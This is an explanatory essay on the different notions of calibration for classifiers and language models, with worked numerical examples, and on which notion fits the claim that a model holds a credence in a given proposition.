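# Which Calibration Measure Matters for Attributing Credences to Classifiers and Language Models

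## What is calibration, and why is it cited as evidence that a model has credences?

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the predicted events happen. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which it gave a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for its other percentages. The idea comes from meteorology. Machine learning researchers now apply it to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both attach probabilities to possible outputs, so anyone with the correct answers can check their calibration.

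People who are unsure of something believe it to some degree, which philosophers call a credence. Some researchers treat calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and observed frequencies, as evidence not only that the probabilities are reliable but also that the model has credences. How well calibration supports this second conclusion depends on what a credence is and on which kind of match was measured.

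### Credences

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) defines credences as mental states that correspond to degrees of confidence in propositions. Its example is the proposition that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. A fan of the film is certain of it, while someone who only half remembers the director's name may lean towards it without being sure. A number between 0 and 1, such as 0.75, represents how confident the person is. A proposition is what a sentence claims, whatever the wording, so a person's credence should stay the same if the question becomes "Was Fincher the director of *Fight Club*?"

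Most philosophers who use the word "credence" take it to name something real. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue that Bayesian decision theory, which connects choices to probabilities and values, is so successful that it must describe some actual state of mind. Whether a computer program could be in such a state is a separate question, and people disagree even about the vocabulary. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a dialogue on a statistics blog, a listener objects when a speaker mentions a model's "beliefs". The speaker suggests "subjective distributions" instead, and the listener objects to "subjective" too.

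### Where a model's probabilities come from

A classifier takes an input, such as the measurements of a flower, and returns a probability for each category on a fixed list. The probabilities add up to 1. For an iris, the output might be 70% setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica, stored as the vector (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). With only two categories, one number is enough, because the second probability is 1 minus the first.

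A language model is also a classifier of a sort, with a very long list of categories. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and its categories are all the tokens in its vocabulary. For each token the network computes a score, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If x_k is the score of token k, its probability is

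p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. T is the temperature, which the user can set: a low value concentrates the probability on the leading tokens and a high value spreads it out. Developers typically train with T = 1.

To produce text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the computation. After "Who directed Fight Club?" it might draw "David" and then "Fincher". The probability of the answer "David Fincher" is the probability of "David" after the question, multiplied by the probability of "Fincher" after the question and "David".

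These numbers are about tokens, whereas a credence is about a proposition, a difference Keeling and Street emphasize. A model can affirm the same proposition with "Yes", "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", and each of these tokens has its own probability. Researchers have several methods for turning such outputs into one number for a proposition, and these methods can give different results. For now, we can assume that someone has chosen a method and has a number q for each yes/no question.

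### Calibration for a yes/no forecast

The standard definition uses the rain forecast. Write X for the information the forecaster has on a given day, h(X) for the probability of rain that the forecaster gives, and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if it rains and Y = 0 if it does not. The forecaster is calibrated if, for every value q,

P(Y = 1 | h(X) = q) = q

The formula means that among all the days with a forecast of q, it rains on a share q of them. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) introduces it with a meteorologist who puts the chance of rain one day at 0.7. The weather on that day can't show whether 0.7 was the right number. Only the long run can count against the meteorologist. If D days got a forecast of 0.7, it should have rained on about 0.7D of them.

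*A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an early table of this kind, which Hallenbeck published in 1920. The table sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten groups by the percentage given. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23%, which is a close match. It followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat too low. With 15 forecasts, however, one more or one fewer rainy day would change the share by almost seven points.

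Calibration is therefore a property of a particular collection of cases, not of a single forecast, so anyone who claims that a model is calibrated needs to specify the cases. Gupta and Ramdas assume that cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and Silva Filho and colleagues mostly limit their survey to classifiers used in the setting where they were calibrated. Suppose a program gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on every question in a quiz. Half of the questions are about films, where the answer is "yes" 90% of the time, and half are about chemistry, where it is "yes" 50% of the time. The overall share of "yes" answers is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the program is perfectly calibrated on this quiz. If three quarters of the questions were about chemistry, the share would fall to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the same program would be miscalibrated.

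If a credence is about one proposition, calibration is awkward evidence for it. The model's calibration record covers its forecast for the *Fight Club* question together with its forecasts for thousands of other questions.

### Two accounts of having a credence

On the mentalist account, a credence is an inner state that helps to cause behaviour. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because she is fairly sure that it will rain and does not want to get wet. Keeling and Street hold that researchers who attribute credences to language models mean them in this sense, because the researchers hope to learn something about how the model processes a question, which a summary of its choices would not provide. They consider it plausible that language models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive.

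Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also look inside the model. They propose to credit a language model with beliefs if it has an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to produce its output. They adopt this standard for a practical reason, which is that a language model's behaviour provides little evidence, while its internal computations can be inspected. They do not claim that every creature with beliefs must have such a representation.

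The interpretationist account attributes beliefs on the basis of behaviour, regardless of a system's inner machinery. In Goldstein and Lederman's formulation, which Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a similar view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but warns that it is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals, because a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe. The dispute between the two accounts continues. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods which map internal representations onto beliefs are too fragile, and that behaviour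 should be the foundation.

Smolin and Wilder tested the interpretationist idea experimentally. They used 500 cases from each of three tasks, which were deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 prompts per case, some requesting a probability and others requesting a decision, with the same stakes described in different ways. For instance, a model should make the same choice whether it is offered a bet that wins two points if the event occurs and loses one if it does not, or is told to act whenever the probability is above one third. The researchers then checked whether a single number per case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back.

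For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order at rates between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The weaker models did much worse, and some of them chose differently when the same problem was presented as a bet. The tests covered only one-off decisions about yes/no matters, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all the results and still deny that the models believe anything. That denial is harder for an interpretationist to defend.

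One feature of this design matters for calibration. To infer the degree of belief, Smolin and Wilder used the model's responses and left out the true outcomes, such as whether the patient did have kidney disease. A model that overestimated every risk by half, and then chose consistently in line with its overestimates, could pass the test with full marks. It would count as having credences, and they would be badly calibrated. (This is an inference from how they fitted their statistical model, and they do not argue it themselves.)

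### The inference from calibration to credence

The argument is that if a model is right 70% of the time when it gives 70%, then it is 70% confident when it gives 70%, in the ordinary sense of having a credence of 0.7. Authors seldom state it in full. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) offers a mild version. It cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues, that language models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be correct, as a sign of some self-knowledge about uncertainty. Its next sentence cites a contrary finding that models fail to report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability.

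The argument is appealing partly because the usual ways of measuring credences do not carry over to language models. An experimenter can pay people to report their credences honestly. One scheme pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false, where x is the number the person announces. Somebody whose credence is p expects to earn p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²), which is largest when they report truthfully, with x = p. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a language model cannot receive the money, and that nobody knows whether it would care about it. Calibration can be tested without payment, using a set of questions and an answer key.

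The argument can mean two quite different things, and they need separate treatment.

On one reading, calibration is evidence that a model has credences, but it isn't necessary for having them, since plenty of overconfident people do, and it might not be sufficient either. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a model without credences is to be calibrated, which could happen in at least two ways. Lin and colleagues, whom Keeling and Street quote, point out that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". Engineers who want useful probabilities can also adjust a model's outputs until they match the observed frequencies, regardless of how the model works internally.

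Some sceptics go further and hold that a language model only predicts the next token, so no success of this kind could show belief. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. Tracking the truth could also help a model predict text. This reply shows that a language model could have credences, but it gives no reason to think that a good calibration score reveals them, since imitation would produce the same score. A mentalist would also want to know that the number affects what the model goes on to do.

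A belief has a current strength, but it also affects how someone responds to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows that a model can reach the same prediction by different routes, for instance by seeing a series of outcomes or by being told the rate, and that the prediction does not determine how the model will respond to new evidence. A calibration test assesses only the prediction, so it cannot distinguish models that would respond differently.

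On the other reading, calibration is part of what it is to have credences. Donald Davidson held that an interpreter cannot make sense of a speaker without assuming that most of what the speaker believes is true, an assumption known as the principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein connect this principle to accuracy, the first of their four conditions for a belief-like representation: the representation should do well on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. They mention calibration as a possible further requirement for questions that nobody could settle, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Their other conditions are coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, and all four come in degrees. If something like this is right, a model whose numbers bore no relation to the truth would have no credences rather than poor ones, or at least there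 would be little point in speaking of its credences. A modest calibration error would not rule out credences in this way.

So a bad result counts more heavily against a model on the second reading than on the first, and a good result is not sufficient on either. Neither reading specifies which measure of calibration to use. A yes/no question requires only one check, because the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no". For questions with more possible answers, Silva Filho and colleagues count at least three definitions of calibration, which agree when there are two categories but differ when there are more. For example, when a classifier gives its top-ranked species of iris a 70% chance, it could be right 70% of the time overall but much less often when that species is setosa. Anyone who wants to conclude that the classifier has a credence of 0.7 in "this flower is a setosa" has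 to say which of these records the conclusion rests on.

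## How do the five notions of calibration differ?

Every notion of calibration compares a stated probability with a frequency in a group of cases, but the notions differ in how they form that group. For example, we could check the iris classifier by collecting all the flowers whose top-ranked species got a 70% chance, whatever the species. If we collected only those whose top-ranked species was setosa, we might find a different share of correct answers.

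In the definitions below, X is the input and Y is the true class, one of K classes. The model returns a vector f(X) = (f_1(X), ..., f_K(X)), where f_k(X) is the probability it assigns to class k. c(X) is the class with the highest probability, and m(X) is that probability, called the confidence. For the iris output (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), c(X) is setosa and m(X) is 0.7.

### The definitions

Confidence calibration groups cases by confidence and ignores which class came top. Among all cases with confidence q, the top answer should be right in a share q:

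P(Y = c(X) | m(X) = q) = q, for every q

Top-label calibration keeps the predicted classes apart. Among the cases where the model ranks class k first with confidence q, class k should be the true one in a share q:

P(Y = k | c(X) = k, m(X) = q) = q, for every k and q

The flowers whose top prediction is setosa at 70% now form one group, and those whose top prediction is virginica at 70% form another. In each group, the prediction must be correct for 70% of the flowers.

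Classwise calibration looks at one class at a time and at every probability the class receives, including the low ones:

P(Y = k | f_k(X) = q) = q, for every k and q

If the model gives virginica a 20% probability on some flowers, then 20% of those flowers should be virginica, even though the model ranked another species first on all of them. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, illustrate why this matters with a diagnosis that gives a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The patient will care a good deal whether the 10% is right.

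Full-distribution calibration groups cases by the whole vector. Among the cases with exactly the output v = (v_1, ..., v_K), each class should occur with its stated probability:

P(Y = k | f(X) = v) = v_k, for every k and v

Among the flowers with the output (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), 70% should be setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica. Flowers with the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) belong to a different group.

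Pooled calibration throws the probabilities of all the options together. Imagine a list with one line for every option of every case, showing the option's probability and whether it was the true one. Among the lines with probability q, a share q should be true:

Σ_k P(Y = k and f_k(X) = q) = q × Σ_k P(f_k(X) = q), for every q

Authors rarely discuss this notion. Kumar and colleagues list "event-pooled calibration" among the alternatives, with a reference but no definition. The claims below about pooled calibration are therefore inferences from the formula.

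Calibration can be very easy to satisfy when it is measured over all the options pooled together. Suppose a program gives a probability of 0.25 to each of the four options in every question of a multiple-choice test. Exactly one option in four is true, so the program is bound to pass, even if the correct option is always labelled A. In that case it would fail classwise calibration, because option A gets 0.25 every time but is true every time.

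### One name for two notions

Gupta and Ramdas introduced top-label calibration in the sense just defined, but other authors had already used the name for confidence calibration, and many still do. The "top-label calibration error" of Kumar and colleagues groups cases by the highest probability alone, so it measures confidence calibration. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives "top-label calibration" as another name for confidence calibration, and *h-calibration* (2025) lists the common error measures for confidence under the heading "top-label". *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (2022), however, uses the term in Gupta and Ramdas's sense.

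The other names are hardly more settled. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) describe a "perplexing variety of names" and introduce a few new ones.

| Notion | Cases grouped by | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | the highest probability | top-label calibration, perfect calibration |
| Top-label | the top answer and its probability | class-wise confidence calibration |
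| Classwise | the probability of one given class | marginal calibration |
| Full-distribution | the whole vector | canonical, joint, strong, multiclass or auto-calibration |
| Pooled | the probability of any option | none in general use |

The term "perfect calibration" is particularly misleading because it names one of the weaker conditions in the table. It goes back to an influential 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues on modern neural networks. "Marginal calibration" also has two meanings. Resin and colleagues use it for a condition weaker than classwise calibration, in which the average predicted probability of each class must equal that class's overall frequency. Readers can tell what a paper measured from its formula, particularly from what is to the right of the vertical bar. If the predicted class does not appear there, "top-label calibration" means confidence calibration.

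### When errors cancel between answers

Gupta and Ramdas explain the difference between confidence and top-label calibration from a patient's point of view. A program that the patient knows is confidence calibrated gives disease D as the most likely diagnosis, with probability 0.6. The patient can conclude that among the people who heard "0.6" about some disease, 60% had the disease the program named for them. But the patient wants to know what fraction of the people who heard "disease D, 0.6" had disease D.

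The two shares can differ greatly. In Gupta and Ramdas's example, half of all patients are of kind a and half are of kind b.

| Patient | Predicted disease | Confidence | Share who have that disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| b | 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Confidence calibration puts both kinds of patient in one group because both have confidence 0.6. The share of correct predictions in that group is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6, which equals the confidence, so the true calibration error is 0. Top-label calibration separates predictions of disease 1 from predictions of disease 2. The gap is |0.2 − 0.6| = 0.4 for disease 1 and |1.0 − 0.6| = 0.4 for disease 2, so the average is 0.4. The program is far too confident when it predicts disease 1 and not nearly confident enough when it predicts disease 2.

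The confidence error can never be larger than the top-label error. Computing the confidence error involves averaging the gaps within each confidence level before taking the absolute value, so gaps of −0.4 and +0.4 cancel. The top-label error uses the absolute value of each gap before averaging, which prevents this cancellation. Gupta and Ramdas derive the inequality from Jensen's inequality.

They grant that confidence calibration is most useful where a model is highly accurate and people trust its answers. High confidence does leave less room for errors to cancel, but rare answers remain exposed. Suppose that a program gives every answer with confidence 0.95 and that one answer in twenty is "grade III cancer". If all the "grade III" answers are wrong and all the others are right, the program is right 95% of the time and its confidence calibration is perfect. (The calculation follows from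 the definition and does not appear in their paper.)

Gupta and Ramdas draw a general rule from the patient's case that the group of cases should be defined by everything the recipient learns. Nobody reports a confidence without its answer, so the answer should help define the group. This is a convincing reason to prefer top-label to confidence calibration when a program reports only its top answer and a confidence. If a program reports all its probabilities, however, the recipient knows the whole vector, so by the same rule the group should consist of the cases with the same vector, which is full-distribution calibration. Gupta and Ramdas do not draw this conclusion, and they regard full-distribution calibration as infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes.

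### Right about the top answer, wrong about the rest

Top-label calibration checks only the probability given to the top answer. A model could output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in every case while the three classes occur with frequencies (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Its top answer is always class 1, which is right 60% of the time, so the model passes the top-label test and therefore the confidence test. It fails the classwise test because class 2 gets 0.3 but occurs in 10% of cases, and class 3 gets 0.1 but occurs in 30%. The gaps between probability and frequency for the three classes are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, an average of about 0.13.

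The model also fails the pooled test, because the only option that ever gets 0.3 is true 10% of the time. Pooled calibration is weak, but unlike the top-label test, it takes account of the lower-ranked options.

In this example the model at least ranks the most likely class first. Resin and colleagues give a similar example in which it does not. The forecast is always (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the actual frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The forecast passes the top-label test, since class 1 gets 0.4 and occurs 40% of the time. But class 2 occurs 50% of the time, so the model ranks the wrong class first. To catch mistakes of this kind, they also define modal calibration, which requires each class to be the most frequent one among the cases where the model ranks it first.

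*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a practical reason to check the probabilities of other answers besides the top one. Its example is two hypothetical classifiers that both give a 90% chance that a camera image shows no living creature. One assigns the remaining 10% to "person", the other to "animal". A check of only the top answer treats the two outputs as equal, although a self-driving car might need to respond to them differently.

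### When errors cancel within a class

A model can pass the confidence, top-label, classwise and pooled tests and still lack full-distribution calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed the standard example, and *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, tabulates it again. In this example, the model's outputs are the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, all equally common.

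| Output of the model | Actual frequencies | How often the top answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.6 |

The confidence is 0.6 in every row. The numbers in the last column average 3.6 / 6 = 0.6, so the model is confidence calibrated.

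The top-label test groups the rows by which class has the predicted probability of 0.6. For class 1, these are the first two rows, where it is the true class with frequency 0.5 and 0.7. The frequencies are 0.7 and 0.5 for class 2 in its two rows, and 0.6 in both rows for class 3. The average for each class is 0.6, so the model passes this test too.

The classwise test needs nine averages, one for each class at each of the three probabilities. Each average covers two rows.

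| Probability given | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.2 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.1 | (0.2 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.1 | (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1 |
| 0.3 | (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3 | (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3 | (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3 |
| 0.6 | (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6 | (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6 | (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6 |

Every average equals the probability given. The pooled test merges the three columns, so the model passes that too.

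Yet the output is wrong in all six rows. The probability of class 3 is always correct, but the model always puts 0.1 too much on one of the other two classes and 0.1 too little on the other. For example, class 2 occurs in 50% of cases when the model gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and in 70% when it gives (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). The classwise test combines these rows because class 2 gets 0.6 in both, and the errors cancel in the average. Someone who reads the whole vector can tell the rows apart and could bet against the model.

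Only a comparison of whole vectors reveals the error. Checking the lower-ranked answers by rank would miss it, because the average frequencies over the six rows exactly match the stated probabilities: 0.3 for the second-ranked class and 0.1 for the third.

### Which notions guarantee which

The implications that hold all do so because groups in which a class is true equally often keep that frequency when merged. If a model has full-distribution calibration, the cases where class k gets probability q can have many different probability vectors, but each vector has q in position k, so class k is true in a share q of the cases with that vector. Merging all these groups gives classwise calibration. Merging only those whose vectors put class k on top gives top-label calibration. *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers* (2020) formally proves the classwise result and the one for the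 highest-ranked answers, and notes that an earlier paper had called these notions weaker without justifying the claim.

Further merging leads to the weaker notions. If we merge the top-label groups across the predicted classes, we get confidence calibration. If we merge the classwise groups across the classes, we get pooled calibration. So there are two separate chains:

full-distribution → top-label → confidence

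full-distribution → classwise → pooled

Resin and colleagues prove that, among full-distribution, top-label, classwise and confidence calibration, no other implications hold. (They do not consider pooled calibration.)

Several surveys nevertheless rank the notions in a single order, with classwise calibration stronger than confidence calibration. Lane argues that classwise calibration is more restrictive because errors on different classes cannot cancel. Maier-Hein and colleagues state that the classwise calibration error is at least as large as the confidence calibration error, which they call "top-label". *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) calls confidence calibration the weakest notion. Silva Filho and colleagues also describe the notions as increasingly strong, but a footnote gives a counterexample with 40 cases in four groups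 of ten.

| Output of the model | Cases truly in class 1, 2, 3 | Top answer right |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 | 4 of 10 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 | 3 of 10 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 | 5 of 10 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 | 7 of 10 |

The model is classwise calibrated. It gives class 1 a probability of 0.4 in the two middle groups, where 3 + 5 = 8 of the 20 cases (40%) belong to that class. It gives class 1 a probability of 0.3 in the other two groups, where 4 + 2 = 6 of the 20 cases (30%) do. The probabilities for classes 2 and 3 also match their frequencies. But the model is not confidence calibrated, because its top answer is right in only 4 + 3 = 7 of the 20 cases (35%) with confidence 0.4.

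Class 1 shows how this happens. When its probability is 0.4, it is the true class in 3 of 10 cases as the top answer and in 5 of 10 as the second. The classwise test averages these to 0.4 and finds no error. Lane is right that classwise calibration prevents errors on different classes from cancelling, but unlike confidence calibration, it lets a class's errors as the top answer cancel its errors as the runner-up. The inequality in *Metrics Reloaded* also fails here, because the classwise error is 0 and the confidence error is 0.025 (a gap of 0.05 in half of the cases).

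Silva Filho and colleagues call such cases rare. A class with a probability above one half is always the top answer, so the classwise and top-label tests group the same cases above that point. A classwise calibrated model can therefore fail the confidence or top-label test only in cases where its confidence is one half or less. This follows from the definitions, though none of these authors states it. The single ranking rarely misleads for a model whose confidence is usually high, but it is unreliable for a model that spreads its probability over many options.

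### Two classes

With only two classes, the probability p of class 1 determines the whole output (p, 1 − p). Grouping cases by the whole output, by the probability of either class, or by the top answer together with its confidence gives the same groups as grouping them by p. For example, if class 1 is rain and class 2 is dry, "rain, 0.8" means p = 0.8 and "dry, 0.8" means p = 0.2. Full-distribution, classwise and top-label calibration are therefore equivalent when there are two classes.

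Confidence calibration uses the confidence without the answer, so it merges days with a forecast of 0.8 for rain and days with a forecast of 0.2, since the confidence in the top answer is 0.8 on both. Suppose a forecaster gives each forecast on half of the days, and it rains on all the days with a forecast of 0.8 and on 40% of the days with a forecast of 0.2. The top answer is "rain" on the first set of days, where it is always right, and "dry" on the second, where it is right 60% of the time. The forecaster is therefore right on 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of days, and confidence calibration is perfect, although both forecasts put the chance of rain 20 points too low. Pooled calibration is also perfect, because with two classes every case contributes one option at the confidence and one at its complement, which makes pooled calibration the same condition as confidence calibration.

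Silva Filho and colleagues, Vaicenavicius and colleagues, and Maier-Hein and colleagues all state that their definitions of calibration, including confidence calibration, are equivalent for two classes. Resin and colleagues state that confidence calibration is still strictly weaker, and the rain forecast shows that they are right. The disagreement may come from work on yes/no problems, where "confidence" often means the probability of "yes", even when it is below one half. The definitions are equivalent when "confidence" is used in that sense.

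Ties are an exception to the equivalence. At (0.5, 0.5) there is no single top answer, so the result depends on the rule for handling ties. Gupta and Ramdas break ties arbitrarily. Resin and colleagues treat the tied classes as a set and check whether the set contains the true class as often as the combined probability implies. Under their rule, a model that always gives (0.5, 0.5) passes the top-label test even if class 1 occurs 70% of the time, because one of the two classes is always true. The classwise test would detect the error. Ties are uncommon in neural networks, but Resin and colleagues point out that they occur in expert forecasts and in models fitted to small samples.

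### The difference in real image classifiers

To find out whether the difference matters in practice, Gupta and Ramdas tested ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2016, on the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. They sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the network looked almost perfectly calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.545 and an accuracy very close to it. But within this bin, the network was right about 20% of the time when it predicted class 1 and about 90% of the time when it predicted class 8.

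These figures come from few pictures. Nearly 92% of the test pictures fell into the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, which leaves about 800 for all the other bins, or roughly ten for each class in each bin. With so few pictures in each group, the accuracies would vary widely by chance alone. The top bin gives a less striking example, but one based on more pictures. The overall gap in that bin was about 0.01, while the gap for predictions of class 4, which made up about 8% of all test pictures, was about 0.05.

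Gupta and Ramdas also compared the overall errors of ResNet-50, ResNet-110, Wide-ResNet-26-10 and DenseNet-121. The top-label error was often two to three times the confidence error, depending on the network and the number of bins, which they varied from 5 to 25. After they recalibrated the networks, the top-label error was still significantly higher in most comparisons. Some of the difference may be noise, since smaller groups produce larger gaps by chance. The networks date from 2016 and 2017, so the ratio shows how far the two measures can diverge but doesn't estimate the difference for current language models.

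The choice of notion can also change which correction looks best. Gupta and Ramdas tested a method that adjusts each class's probabilities separately, then rescales them to add up to 1. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it reduced ResNet-50's top-label error from 0.118 to 0.081, the best result of any method they tried. But the classwise error rose slightly, from 0.0022 to 0.0023. Without the rescaling, the classwise error fell to 0.0016, but the probabilities no longer had to add up to 1. Kumar and colleagues mention a similar reversal in earlier work. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, did better on confidence calibration than a method with separate settings for each class, but worse on class-by-class calibration.

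The figures for ResNet-50 also show why error values for different notions are not comparable. Its classwise error is about fifty times smaller than its top-label error, but the classwise figure is an average over 100 classes. For any given picture, most of those classes get a probability close to zero and are indeed absent, which lowers the average however well or badly calibrated the network is on the few classes to which it gives a substantial probability.

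## Which notion matches the proposition the credence is about?

Suppose a diagnostic program gives a patient a 60% probability of having disease D, 30% of having E and 10% of having F. Someone who thinks that the program has credences could describe this output in at least four ways. They could say that the program is 60% sure that its answer is right, that it is 60% sure that the patient has disease D, or that it is 30% sure that the patient has disease E, an answer it did not choose. They could also say that it has a credence function, a rule that assigns a number to every answer in the partition, with the values 60%, 30% and 10%.

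These descriptions concern different propositions, so different records are relevant to them. The matching below is an inference from the definitions of calibration. It assumes that a credence's record consists of the cases in which the program has an equally strong credence in the same kind of proposition.

### Four attributions and their records

The proposition "my answer is right" is true when Y = c(X), whichever disease c(X) is. The program has a credence of 60% in this proposition exactly when its confidence is 60%, and the proposition is true in the share of those cases that the program gets right. Confidence calibration therefore tests the claim that the program is "60% sure that its answer is right".

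That credence is about the program's answer, not about the disease. For example, suppose a student usually gets 60% of geography questions right and can't remember what she wrote for question 7. She can be 60% sure that her answer was right without having any view about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra. If she remembers that she wrote "Canberra", and is consistent, the two credences must be equal, because her answer is right if and only if Canberra is the capital. But her record on answers in general isn't her record on Canberra. In Gupta and Ramdas's example of the two diseases, the overall record matched the confidence, but the record on each disease was far off.

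The proposition "this patient has disease D" is true when Y = D, so we leave out patients with some other top diagnosis. If we keep those whose top diagnosis was D at 60%, we get top-label calibration. Classwise calibration instead uses everyone for whom D received 60%, which is the group defined by the proposition and the number alone. The two groups are identical at 60%, but at 40% D might be the top diagnosis for one patient and the runner-up for another. Top-label calibration then separates these patients by whether the program chose D, which is not part of the proposition. It therefore fits the attribution "its answer is D, and it is 40% sure of D" better than "it is 40% sure of D".

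For "30% sure of disease E", top-label calibration is no help, because E was not the top answer. Classwise calibration, which also checks the lower probabilities, is the natural test. Gupta and Ramdas also define a finer notion, top-K-label calibration, which keeps runners-up with runners-up. If c_r(X) is the answer in rank r and m_r(X) is its probability, the condition is

P(Y = k | c_r(X) = k, m_r(X) = q) = q, for every k and q, and for each rank r down to K

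Here K is the number of ranks to check, which can be smaller than the number of classes. This notion suits someone who thinks being the second choice is part of what we are attributing.

The values of a credence function all belong to the same state, so the function matches the frequencies only if all its values match in the same group of cases. Classwise calibration does not guarantee this. In the example with the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, each number in an output matches the average frequency over a different pair of rows, but no row matches as a whole. Only full-distribution calibration compares the whole function with a single group.

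| Attribution | Proposition | Cases in the record | Notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure that its answer is right | Y = c(X) | top answer at 60%, whatever it is | confidence |
| 60% sure that this is disease D, its answer | Y = D | top answer D at 60% | top-label |
| 30% sure of E, which it did not choose | Y = E | E at 30% | classwise |
| has the credence function (60%, 30%, 10%) | one for each disease | the same three probabilities | full-distribution |

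None of these attributions leads to pooled calibration, which ignores what the proposition is about. Yet definitions of calibration for credences often have this form. Keeling and Street, for example, call a language model's estimates calibrated if 80% of the propositions to which it assigns 80% are true.

### The reference-class problem

A frequency is relative to a set of cases, which philosophers call a reference class. A fair die lands on 1 in one sixth of all throws but in one third of the throws that land on an odd number. A patient also belongs to many classes, such as people with a fever, people over 50 and people for whom the program gives a particular output. Disease D may have a different frequency in each. The reference-class problem is to say which of these frequencies a credence should match, and why.

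A careless choice of reference class can lead to absurd results. In *Calibration*, van Fraassen (1983) imagines being asked in Toronto whether there will be precipitation today and whether there will be snow. He answers one in five for precipitation, based on the almanac, and one in three for snow, because he sees that it is a cold, overcast December day. Each number is a correct frequency for some class of days, but together they make snow more likely than precipitation, even though snow is a form of precipitation.

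One way to avoid grouping events into classes would be to require a credence to match an event's objective chance rather than a frequency, since a single event can have a chance. Dunn mentions this proposal, by Alan Hájek, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*. Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, objects to theories of this type that, on some prominent views, everything that has already happened has a chance of 0 or 1, so an intermediate credence about the past could never match. Most questions that people put to classifiers and language models are about matters already settled, such as whether a patient has a disease or who directed *Fight Club*.

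Tang also gives an example in which frequency is clearly a better guide to credence than chance is. Jack tells the truth 60% of the time and talks only about matters that are already settled. Someone who knows only this about Jack should give each of his statements a credence of 0.6, even though each statement's chance of being true is 0 or 1.

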